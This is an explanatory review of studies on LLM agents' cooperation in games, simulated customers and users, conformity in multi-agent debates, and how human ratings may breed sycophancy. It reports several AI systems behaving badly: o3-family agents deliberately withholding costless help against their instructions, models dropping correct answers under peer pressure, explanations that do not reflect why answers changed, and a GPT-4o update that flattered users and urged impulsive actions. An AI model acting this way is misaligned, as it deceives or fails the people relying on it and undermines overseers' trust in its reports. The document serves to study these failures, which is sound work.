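The last two columns are almost identical, so both sides cooperated about equally often and neither exploited the other much more than it was exploited. The cooperative strategies matched their opponents' level of cooperation, as tit for tat would, rather than letting themselves be exploited. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategy unexpectedly cooperated 41% of the time even against another aggressive strategy. That looks like a failure to play aggressively, although two such players earn more together than two that consistently defect.

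These figures have no human comparison. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares five small open models with people, using slightly different payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0). It sets 100 rounds of the models' play against a 2022 experiment in which people either kept the same partner or changed partners.

| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
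|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |

People cooperated about half as much when their partners changed, which makes sense because a stranger may never get the chance to return the favour. Qwen cooperated about as much as before, and Phi cooperated more. These agents are therefore too cooperative to stand in for people when partners change.

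They also earned more than people. Qwen scored 300 points in each condition, while people averaged 212 with a fixed partner and 157 with changing ones. Each model played another agent built on the same model, so Qwen's partner was always as generous as Qwen. None of the models faced a persistent defector, so the study can't show whether they would have let one exploit them.

Qwen's perfect score may reflect a habit of choosing the first option rather than a preference for cooperation. Gao and Raffo called the moves blue and yellow to hide the nature of the game. Blue, the cooperative move, came first in the prompt, and the model had to answer with a single letter. Repeating the game with the colours swapped would easily settle the question.

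### The same average by a different route

An agent could also match people's overall rate of cooperation for the wrong reasons. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) recreated a large human experiment in which each player has several neighbours and makes one choice per round that applies to all of them. They tried nine open models on a grid of 625 players, then studied the closest match, a version of Llama 4, in more detail.

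The Llama agents cooperated slightly less than people on both networks. On the grid, the agents cooperated 29.1% of the time and people 36.8%. On the second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the figures were 31.4% and 40.5%. As with people, the agents' cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off.

The resemblance was weaker for individual players. People on the grid ranged from habitual defectors to frequent cooperators, and their cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the agents. The agents also reacted differently to their neighbours. After a player cooperated, the chance of cooperating again depended on how many neighbours had also cooperated, and the agents' rates differed from the human ones by an average of 39 percentage points. These errors can still produce a reasonable overall cooperation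 rate if they offset errors made after a defection.

Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced the mismatch from 39 points to 25. The agents' lack of ordinary human inconsistency may therefore explain some of the mismatch, but most of it remained.

This game is a poor test of exploitation, because a player facing a defector earns nothing from that neighbour whether they cooperate or defect. In the version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with a defector would earn 0 points instead of 1 each time.

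### Withholding help that costs nothing

An over-agreeable agent should at least help when helping does it no harm. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with groups of ten agents, all running on the same model. Each agent's tasks required information that other agents held. It could ask for this information, and the holder could send a copy without losing anything. All the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue.

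Simple software that always asked, always shared and submitted its work on time completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, and the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software asks, agents share | Agents ask, software shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
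| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The three OpenAI models in the table did very well when software shared the information for them, so they understood the task. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models were withholding information, and found that they had explicitly decided to do so in their private reasoning. A small bonus for each piece shared helped these models, while models that struggled with the procedure needed clearer instructions.

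The o3-mini result is puzzling, though. When its agents did their own asking, they answered 94.6% of requests, and the group did much better than when software asked for them. The software sent a request to every holder of every missing piece in every round, so the agents may have struggled with that many messages rather than refused to help. Withholding is a more convincing explanation for o3 and GPT-5-mini, which answered only 60% and 45% of requests in the ordinary version.

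People did not do this task, so the results can't show whether the agents were less helpful than a human team. But the agents fell far short of their instructions, even though the models had all been trained as helpful assistants. Training a model to help users evidently does not guarantee that it will help other agents.

### Training an agent on its own payoff

Developers who want a tougher agent could reward it for the points it earns. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that this makes agents too tough. They trained several open models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. The games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its name removed, a game in which agents divide hats, books and balls, and one in which they exchange messages before dividing coins.

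The models started out fairly cooperative and became greedy in all three games. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as part of a fixed environment. Whatever the other player does in a given round, defecting earns more, so training makes defection more likely. Training has the same effect on the other agent, and each ends up with 1 point per round instead of the 3 they could have had by cooperating.

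GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that had not been through this training, also cooperated too much with the greedy agents when running at low reasoning effort. This is over-cooperation in the strict sense, unlike the mutual cooperation in Gao and Raffo's games, because the model kept giving to partners that exploited it.

Piche and colleagues' remedy is a training method called Advantage Alignment. An "advantage" is how much better a move turned out than the average for that situation. Standard training strengthens a move according to the agent's own advantage, $A_t$. The new method adds a term for the other player's advantage, $B_t$:

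$$A_t + \beta\gamma B_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k$$

The sum measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. The number $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight on older rounds shrinks, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term.

For example, suppose a generous move lowers the agent's advantage by half a point and gives the other player one point, and that $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5. If the agent's earlier rounds add up to +2, the total is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 2 = +0.5, and training encourages the move. If they add up to −2, the total is −1.5, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to be generous only when its earlier rounds have gone well.

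Agents trained this way earned more together than the greedy ones and punished players who took advantage of them. A new agent trained to beat one of them didn't learn to exploit it. However, the method requires access to the other player's rewards during training. A developer has those rewards when training an agent against copies of itself, but a company building a buyer agent usually can't see how a rival's seller agent is scored.

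These experiments show that a later stage of training can remove the agents' original cooperativeness, but they don't show where it came from. The effect of training also depends on the reward. In the trading study mentioned earlier, reinforcement learning made agents too eager to close deals.

### Simulated customers are patient and polite

Developers often test a customer-service agent by having a second model play the customer. If the simulated customer is easier to deal with than a real one, the agent will look better than it is.

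Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared human and simulated customers on τ-bench, a set of airline and retail problems. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and had 31 models play the same parts. All the customers dealt with the same service agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

When GPT-4o played the customer, it wrote short messages in 1% of its turns, while people did so in 29%. It used polite wording in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and suggested another approach in 19.1%, against 8.4% for people. People might instead complain that a fee was ridiculous. The service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

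Agreeableness explains only part of that gap. The simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, which makes the agent's job easier whether the customer is friendly or hostile. The human participants were playing a role, with instructions to book a flight or return an item, so they had no reason to change their minds.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parents were free to walk away, and in 793 of the conversations the parent eventually paid. Chen stopped a sample of conversations at several points, had a model write the parent's next message, and compared it with what the parent had actually written. Another model classified both messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to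 buy.

Among parents who never bought, 25.1% of real messages were resistant, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The parent was considering the offer in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote only "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. After a sales pitch, real parents were considering the offer 45% of the time and simulated parents 75%, so a company that tuned its sales agent on simulated parents would end up with an agent that pitches too much.

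The true gap may be larger, because Chen could compare messages only where the parent had replied, and many people refuse a salesperson by not replying.

Chen also told the model that it could be uninterested or impatient. Its messages had been 0.24 of a step too keen on average, and the new prompt removed this excess. But the messages were still slightly too keen for parents who never bought (by 0.10) and were now too reluctant for those who did (by 0.19). Chen concludes that the prompt only moved the error from one group to the other.

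That judgment seems too harsh, because the model wasn't told which parents would pay. If 100 parents have conversations that look the same so far, and half of them will later pay, even a perfect simulator would have to give both halves the same mix of replies. The simulated parents would then seem too keen compared with the half who never pay and too reluctant compared with the half who do, which is the pattern Chen found. The simple instruction may have fixed most of the error that could be fixed.

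### Some simulated users argue too much

Newer models simulating users can push back more than real people do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. The table shows how often the user's next message, when there was one, disputed what the assistant had said.

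| Simulator | After a challenge: real, simulated | After an endorsement: real, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.5%, 27.1% | 8.2%, 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.7%, 33.8% | 7.9%, 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2%, 43.4% | 9.4%, 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.2%, 13.5% | 9.4%, 7.1% |

Only Haiku was milder than the real users. Luna's result is the strangest, since it objected just as often when the assistant agreed with it. Its objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. After the assistant agreed with it, Luna disputed 16% of the positions that a judge model considered correct and 58% of those the judge considered incorrect. Real users disputed 7% and 12%, respectively.

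In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the edge. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, simulating that user, explained why the argument was wrong. This was hardly sycophantic, but Luna had abandoned the position it was meant to hold, and a study that counted only agreement would have missed this.

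Huang's results are compatible with Chen's. A model can be quick to correct a factual mistake but slow to turn down a purchase, because these are different kinds of disagreement.

### User models built from base models

Most simulated users are assistant models prompted to act like users. Researchers can also train a model on the users' side of real conversations, starting from either a base model or an assistant. If assistant training leaves a lasting tendency to agree with others, the version that starts from an assistant should give in more easily than the one that starts from a base model.

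Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, made this comparison with two sizes of Llama model, using about 344,000 WildChat conversations. In one test, the user asked a question such as who sang a certain song. The assistant said it didn't know and suggested a different topic, and the researchers counted how often the simulated user stuck to the original question. The results for the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, were:

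| Simulated user | Stuck to its question | Ended conversations when real users did | Sounded human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with a prompt | 78.1% | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| User model built from the assistant | 97.8% | 57.0 | 56.5 |
| User model built from the base model | 94.7% | 63.5 | 80.2 |

The last two columns are scores out of 100. The user model built from a base model sounded much more human and was better at stopping at the right time. But it was slightly easier to distract than the one built from an assistant, and the smaller models showed the same difference (93.6% against 98.0%). If assistant training left a lasting tendency to go along, we would expect the opposite.

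The prompted assistant gave way more often than either, which Naous and colleagues suspect is related to sycophancy. If so, training on users' messages removed the sycophancy. The experiment can't show which stage of assistant training caused it, because the assistant had been through every stage and the researchers did not run this test on the untrained base model. They also did not measure how often real people stick to their question. Many would probably accept a change of subject, so a rate of 98% may be too high.

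Starting from a base model didn't prevent role confusion either. Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8B, the larger of Naous and colleagues' base-derived models, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Its makers had trained it only to write users' messages, so a habit of playing the assistant can't easily explain this. Some of the echoing among hotel customers may also have a different cause.

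Later work is divided on whether a base model or an assistant model is the better starting point for simulating users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found in a preliminary test on writing tasks that a small Qwen base model behaved more like real users than its assistant version. The test compared only one pair of models, and its measure covered everything from message length to how users give feedback. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) started from a Llama assistant and used reinforcement learning to reward messages that a detector mistook for human ones. Further training can evidently undo habits left by assistant training, since the resulting model passed a test of naturalness in 71.8% of conversations, compared with 10.2%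 for GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt.

### More cooperative than whom?

Agents cooperate more than people when small models play games with strangers and when assistants are prompted to act as reluctant customers. They cooperate less than people in one-shot dilemmas, and the newest simulated users often argue more than real ones. As with echoing, assistant training alone can't explain this. A more consistent difference is that agents cooperate and object at the wrong times. People cooperate less with strangers and object more when someone contradicts them, while Qwen's cooperation didn't change when its partners did and Luna objected to its own opinions. Making such agents less agreeable overall would correct the averages but wouldn't fix that problem.

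## Debating agents who give up correct answers

An agent in a debate has to answer a question correctly, so if it agrees too readily, it gives up a correct answer rather than an interest such as a budget. This makes the damage easier to measure than in a shop or a simulated town, because researchers can check every answer against a key.

In a multi-agent debate, several models first answer the same question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own, often for several rounds. Finally, the group takes a majority vote, or a judge model picks an answer. The process is meant to help the agents catch one another's mistakes.

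### Peacemakers and troublemakers

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B debate multiple-choice questions for five rounds. They defined sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. GPT-5-mini read the dialogue and scored each agent's sycophancy from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo).

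A second measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers debates in which the agents start out disagreeing and at least one is right. It is the share of these debates that end without everyone agreeing on the right answer. The name is a little misleading, because a debate that ends with the agents still disagreeing counts as a collapse even if nobody gave in.

Agents with higher sycophancy scores also abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of that correlation comes from how sycophancy was scored, since GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for answers that changed to match those of other agents.

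The table gives accuracy for the better model answering alone, for a debate, and for a debate with a judge.

| Debaters | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama | 66.5%, 65.8%, 72.3% | 85.5%, 81.0%, 86.5% |
| Two Qwens | 66.5%, 66.6%, 71.1% | 85.5%, 83.6%, 86.7% |
| Three Qwens | 66.5%, 72.1%, 72.8% | 85.5%, 85.6%, 86.1% |
| Two Qwens and a Llama | 66.5%, 73.0%, 74.2% | 85.5%, 85.9%, 86.7% |

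Debate made pairs less accurate on everyday reasoning but groups of three more accurate on exam questions. A judge may have helped pairs so much because two debaters who still disagree have no majority.

Yao and colleagues then wrote eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" who readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony above accuracy, and tried them in every combination. They recommend mixing the two types, but the evidence for this is weak. Two Qwen models debating CommonsenseQA questions scored between 82.0% and 83.9% depending on their personas, compared with 83.6% without any. Two peacemakers did worst, but the best of 45 combinations beat the no-persona score by only a quarter of a point, which could easily be luck. When Qwen debated Llama on the same questions, the best pair was two troublemakers, and it still did worse than Qwen alone.

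### Debating or just thinking again

A group of three models can beat a single model by voting, without any discussion. Revising an answer can also help, even without comments from others. To measure what discussion adds, researchers need a comparison group that votes and revises but never communicates.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made this comparison with teams of ten copies of a small model. In the debates, each agent read the other nine agents' answers before revising its own. In the control, which they call isolated self-correction, each agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own answer.

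| Model | Maths: debate, self-correction | Exam questions: debate, self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8%, 61.0% | 60.7%, 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3%, 41.0% | 45.0%, 47.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 20.7%, 48.3% | 62.0%, 65.3% |

Self-correction did better than debate every time, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In another control, agents read worked solutions to unrelated problems. On the maths problems, this helped Qwen more (63.2%) than reading its peers' solutions to the problem it was solving.

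In maths, Ministral agents with a correct answer lost it 70% of the time. This is the most extreme apparent case of surrender, but many of the lost answers may have been cut off by the limit of 350 tokens per reply. The agents rarely switched to the group's most common answer, and in a trial run on the exam questions, the same limit made 82% of Ministral's debate answers unreadable. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit for the exam questions but not for maths.

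In the maths debates, Qwen's agents fixed wrong answers 18.8% of the time and dropped correct ones 6.9% of the time. Their revisions therefore helped on balance, but agents working alone improved more.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, got a similar result with five GPT-4o agents. On questions that had divided the group, 37% of answers changed when the agents reconsidered without seeing one another's answers. A study that counted every changed answer as conformity would therefore greatly overestimate conformity. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether or not the agents had read one another's reasoning.

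### Three peers who are wrong

Kumarappan and Mujoo measured yield, the share of correct answers lost to pressure from peers. Peers in a real debate are sometimes right, so the researchers had theirs always argue for a wrong answer. They chose 400 humanities questions on which Llama 3.1 8B, answering alone, gave the correct option a probability above 80%. They then instructed three other small models to argue persuasively for the same wrong option. Llama read their arguments and answered once, with no further discussion.

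| What the model read | Yield |
|---|---|
| Three unnamed arguments | 35.75% |
| A user insisting on the wrong answer | 44% |
| Three named models, and a line declaring that they all agree | 75.75% |
| Three unnamed arguments, and the same kind of line | 81% |
| The named models' arguments, presented as Llama's own earlier messages | 97.75% |

The user in the second row was aggressive, claiming to have "no patience for incorrect answers", but had much less effect than three polite peers. When the user's claim was repeated to make the message as long as the peers' arguments, yield rose only to 45.5%.

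Kumarappan and Mujoo's follow-up tests suggest that declaring a consensus matters less than they conclude. They consider it the main cause of yielding because adding the declaration to the unnamed arguments raised yield from 35.75% to 81%. But the prompt with unnamed arguments doesn't state which option each peer chose, so the added line also supplies the letter of the peers' answer. When they replaced that line with "The correct answer is X", which doesn't mention agreement, yield was 69.75%. Declaring a consensus therefore accounts for perhaps 11 of the 45 points.

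That plain sentence produced a yield of 64% even without any arguments. It is almost identical to the words that ended every prompt, "The correct answer is (", which forced the model to give a letter next. Some of the yield may therefore come from the model completing a phrase it had just read. Copying can't explain all of it, though, because the yield also depended on the source of the claim. It was 82% for "3 out of 3 sources", 65% for "100 out of 100 sources", and only 40% for "Another AI model said the answer is X".

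Kumarappan and Mujoo based these figures on whether the model's internal activity was closer to the pattern typical of the right answer or of a wrong one, not on the letters the model chose. About a fifth of the arguments meant to persuade the model accidentally supported the right answer, and leaving out the affected questions raised the main yield from 75.75% to 85%.

### Base models yield too

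In their most important test of the cause, Kumarappan and Mujoo repeated the experiment on base models, which have had no assistant training. They compared the base and assistant versions of four model families under three kinds of pressure, using only questions that both versions could answer. The base model yielded at least as much as its assistant version in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

The next table shows how often the base model and then the assistant yielded. For this table, each model was asked all the questions it could answer on its own, so the figures differ slightly from those used for the count of 10.

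| Family | Named peers | Unnamed peers who agree | Presented as its own messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9%, 75.8% | 90.6%, 81.0% | 100%, 97.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.2%, 87.2% | 73.5%, 56.8% | 96.3%, 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5%, 15.2% | 50.0%, 24.6% | 56.9%, 49.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.8%, 8.3% | 7.6%, 10.7% | 92.1%, 43.2% |

A model that was never trained on human ratings can also abandon correct answers when its peers disagree, so preference training can't be the only reason models do this. This is the clearest evidence so far against the usual explanation, at least for this kind of agreement.

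Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that preference training reduces yield, crediting RLHF with making Qwen more resistant. But the comparison covers assistant training as a whole, so supervised fine-tuning may be the cause instead. Assistant training also raised Mistral's yield to named peers by 29 points, so it doesn't always help.

The base models may also have yielded for a different reason. If the text gives B as the answer three times and then breaks off at "The correct answer is (", B is the natural continuation, whether or not the model tends to defer. An assistant might give the same letter because it treats its peers as people to please. Asking both versions to answer in their own words would help separate copying from deference, although base models are not very good at answering questions that way.

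### Where the answer changes

Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another, to find where in the model the wrong answer takes over. Llama 3.1 8B processes a prompt through 32 layers in sequence, and each layer updates the state that eventually determines the next word.

For the question about Kant, the researchers saved the model's internal state from the run in which it answered alone and correctly chose "a good will". They then repeated the run in which it read its peers' text, replacing the state at the end of the prompt with the saved one at a single layer. If they do this at a layer where the state already encodes the wrong answer, the model goes back to "a good will". Replacing the state at an earlier layer may not work, because later layers can still pick up the wrong answer from the peers' text.

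Over all 400 questions, the peers lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.76. Patching recovered none of this at layers 10 to 12, 0.29 at layer 14, 0.67 at layer 16, and nearly all of it from layer 18 on. The wrong answer therefore displaces the correct one between layers 14 and 18. This happens through attention, the part of the model that carries information from one word to another. Mistral 7B gave the same result in the same layers.

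These may just be the layers where the model settles on any answer. With no peers present, a simple classifier could read the correct letter from Llama's internal state about 41% of the time at layer 14 and 80% at layer 19. If so, the experiment found where the model forms a multiple-choice answer, which peer pressure then affects, rather than a separate mechanism for giving in. The location also doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

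### One peer who is right

Kumarappan and Mujoo recommend including a dissenter as a remedy. When they replaced one of the three wrong peers with one who argued for the correct answer, yield fell by 54 to 73 points.

| How the peers' arguments arrived | Three wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 75.75% | 5.25% |
| As the model's own earlier messages | 97.75% | 24.5% |
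| As the output of a software tool | 97.75% | 44.25% |

A dissenting peer in the user's message still cut yield to 13% when it named the right answer but gave no argument for it. The best of five warning prompts, which told the model to be sceptical of claims about what other models had said, lowered yield by 65 points against named peers but by only 14 when the wrong answer came without a source.

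Other studies found smaller benefits from a correct dissenter. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 larger open models. With a correct dissenter present, the share of correct answers lost fell by 7.5 points on exam questions and 16 on factual recall. In an experiment with GPT-4o, Hao and colleagues found that one correct peer out of four raised accuracy only from 5.6% to 14.0%, while two raised it to 61.2%.

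The remedy is also hard to apply because the dissenter has to be right. Hussain and Nielbo tried a devil's advocate who proposed a second wrong answer, and it made almost no difference. To choose a correct dissenter, a designer would have to know in advance which agent was right, which would make the debate unnecessary. An extra agent built on the same model may also share its mistakes, as Anthropic's shop manager did when it approved most requests for leniency.

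### Larger models and other formats

Kumarappan and Mujoo tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Hussain and Nielbo tested models with 14 to 70 billion, and one of their three tests had no answer options. Each model answered alone and then again after reading that four peers agreed on a wrong answer.

| Test | Correct answers that switched to the peers' answer |
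|---|---|
| MMLU (broad multiple choice) | 22.8% |
| GPQA (hard science, multiple choice) | 54.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers in the model's own words) | 71.0% |

The effect therefore extends beyond very small models and multiple choice. Size made no measurable difference within this group, but individual models' rates ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU. Some of the correct answers that models gave up were probably lucky guesses. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that a model had also kept against a single wrong peer, the rates fell to 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

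For a rough human comparison, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong group on about 32% of the critical trials. The tasks differ too much to show whether models or people conform more.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models conform too. All the models it tested moved towards the group's answer when it was close to their own, but they hardly moved towards answers that were far from their own. Ten peers were no more persuasive than five.

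The forced answer format is a more serious problem for Kumarappan and Mujoo's figures. When they repeated one test without the words "The correct answer is (", yield to four wrong peers was 68% instead of 80%. However, that result depended heavily on calibration. With a larger calibration set, the apparent yield was 49% when all four peers were wrong and 38.5% when all four were right, a difference of only 10.5 points. They argue that the larger set was a poorer match for the test questions, which may be true, but the size of the effect without the forced format is still uncertain.

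Their prompts also omitted the model's own earlier answer, which debaters can normally see. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), a small Qwen model gave in to a unanimous group on 8% of questions when its first answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden. Agents in a real debate might therefore give in much less often than Kumarappan and Mujoo's model did.

### When it makes sense to listen

An agent that isn't sure of its answer has good reason to take others seriously. Even a fairly confident one may be right to switch. Suppose that an agent gives option D a probability of 80% and divides the rest equally among A, B and C. Three peers, each right 60% of the time, all choose B. (These numbers are invented.) A peer is then 4.5 times as likely to choose B if B is correct as if D is. If the peers make their mistakes independently, their combined evidence favours B by a factor of

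$$4.5^3 \approx 91$$

The agent started out thinking D was 12 times as likely as B. After hearing from its three peers, it should think B is about 7.6 times as likely as D, and switch to B. If it had started out 99% sure of D, it should have stayed with D. An agent that starts out 80% sure of D should also stay with D if the three peers are really repeating one opinion, because their answers then favor B by a factor of only 4.5, which is less than 12.

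Yielding may therefore have been reasonable even with Kumarappan and Mujoo's threshold of 80%. Nothing available to the model showed that its peers had instructions to argue for a wrong answer.

There is good evidence that models change their answers more often when they are uncertain. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 accepted a user's new suggestion on 5.5% of economics questions when it had been certain and 21.9% when it had not. Their test involved a user rather than peers, but Hussain and Nielbo found a similar pattern in groups. Models gave up correct answers most often in the subjects where they were least accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects. Peers that gave a short reason were slightly more persuasive than those that only stated an answer, and peers that claimed to be certain were less persuasive.

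Uncertainty doesn't explain every switch, since Guo and colleagues' models still changed their answers in 10% to 29% of the cases where they had been certain, depending on the subject. The researchers call this pure sycophancy and attribute it to preference training, but they did not test base models, and Kumarappan and Mujoo's results show why that comparison is needed.

Listening to peers also has benefits that measuring how often agents yield does not capture. Hao and colleagues examined 960 cases in which an agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone and then switched to a peer's. The switch corrected a mistake in 349 cases, replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 295, and exchanged one wrong answer for another in 316.

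Telling agents to stand firm therefore also makes them more likely to reject valid corrections. The strongest published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested, a prompt called Reflection, helped models keep 7.9 points more of their correct answers on MMLU, but made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction from peers who were right. At those rates, the prompt does more good than harm only if the peers are right in fewer than about a third of the disagreements, since 7.9/(7.9 + 15.3) is 34%. All five prompts that asked for an immediate answer had a similar trade-off.

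Working through the problem first was the exception, but only in subjects such as maths and physics, where a model can derive the answer. There it gave models evidence that did not come from the group, and they became better at both keeping correct answers and accepting corrections.

### Who persuades whom

Agents that weigh evidence sensibly should be influenced more by a peer's reliability than by its status. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Convinced Whom?* by changing how the prompt described a peer to three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds that an agent chose the peer's answer over its own, calculated from the logarithms in the paper.

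| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor track record to a strong one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| From an ordinary person to a professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

All three models gave more weight to the record, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. In Qwen, the peers' reasoning had about twice the influence of their answers alone. This looks more like weighing evidence than simple agreeableness.

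They also found that labelling a peer's text as the agent's own earlier answer, without changing a word, multiplied the odds of the agent choosing it by between 2.1 and 3.7, which is harder to call sensible. This may explain why yield was almost 98% when Kumarappan and Mujoo presented the wrong arguments as Llama's own messages. The model may have been sticking to what looked like its own opinion, which is closer to stubbornness than to agreeableness.

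Batra and colleagues also made agents answer right after reading their peers' arguments, before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen's answers that changed during debate, 65% had already changed to the final answer at that point, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. The explanation an agent writes after changing its answer may therefore have little to do with why it changed. Such explanations could mislead a judge model that looks for independent reasoning in the transcript, as in Yao and colleagues' sycophancy score. The change itself may still be reasonable, since the agent had already read its peers' arguments.

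*Silent Dissent* looked for signs that agents that gave in still held their original view. In all four models, the agents' internal activity still contained the intermediate fact behind their first answer. But the agents could have worked that fact out again from the question, so its presence doesn't prove that they privately disagreed.

For the group, the main cost of discussion was that agents began to make the same mistakes. Compared with a simple vote on the first answers, debate raised accuracy by about one point in two of Batra and colleagues' models and by an uncertain half point in the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than when agents reconsidered alone. To measure how much independent evidence a group of three still provides, the researchers used

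$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong. If they err independently, $\rho$ is 0 and the group counts as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, $\rho$ is 1 and it counts as one. On questions that had initially divided them, three agents counted as 1.7 to 2.1 voters after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone, and as only 1.02 to 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate. By then, an agent that was 80% sure of its answer would have little reason to change it just because the others agreed.

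## How a taste for agreement in human ratings can spread through training

Kumarappan and Mujoo's base models gave up correct answers without any preference training, but that training could still make models more likely to do so. Researchers have examined each step from the raters' choices to the finished model, and the usual explanation, that models learn to agree because raters prefer agreement, holds only under certain conditions.

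### What raters preferred in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the crowdworkers picked. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

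The researchers then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the bare correction gave no explanation, while the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

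Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so Sharma and colleagues thought that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which the usual explanation leaves out, had probably contributed.

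### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

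The people who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, and its release checks included no test for sycophancy. This is good evidence that people can reward agreeable answers, at least in the short term.

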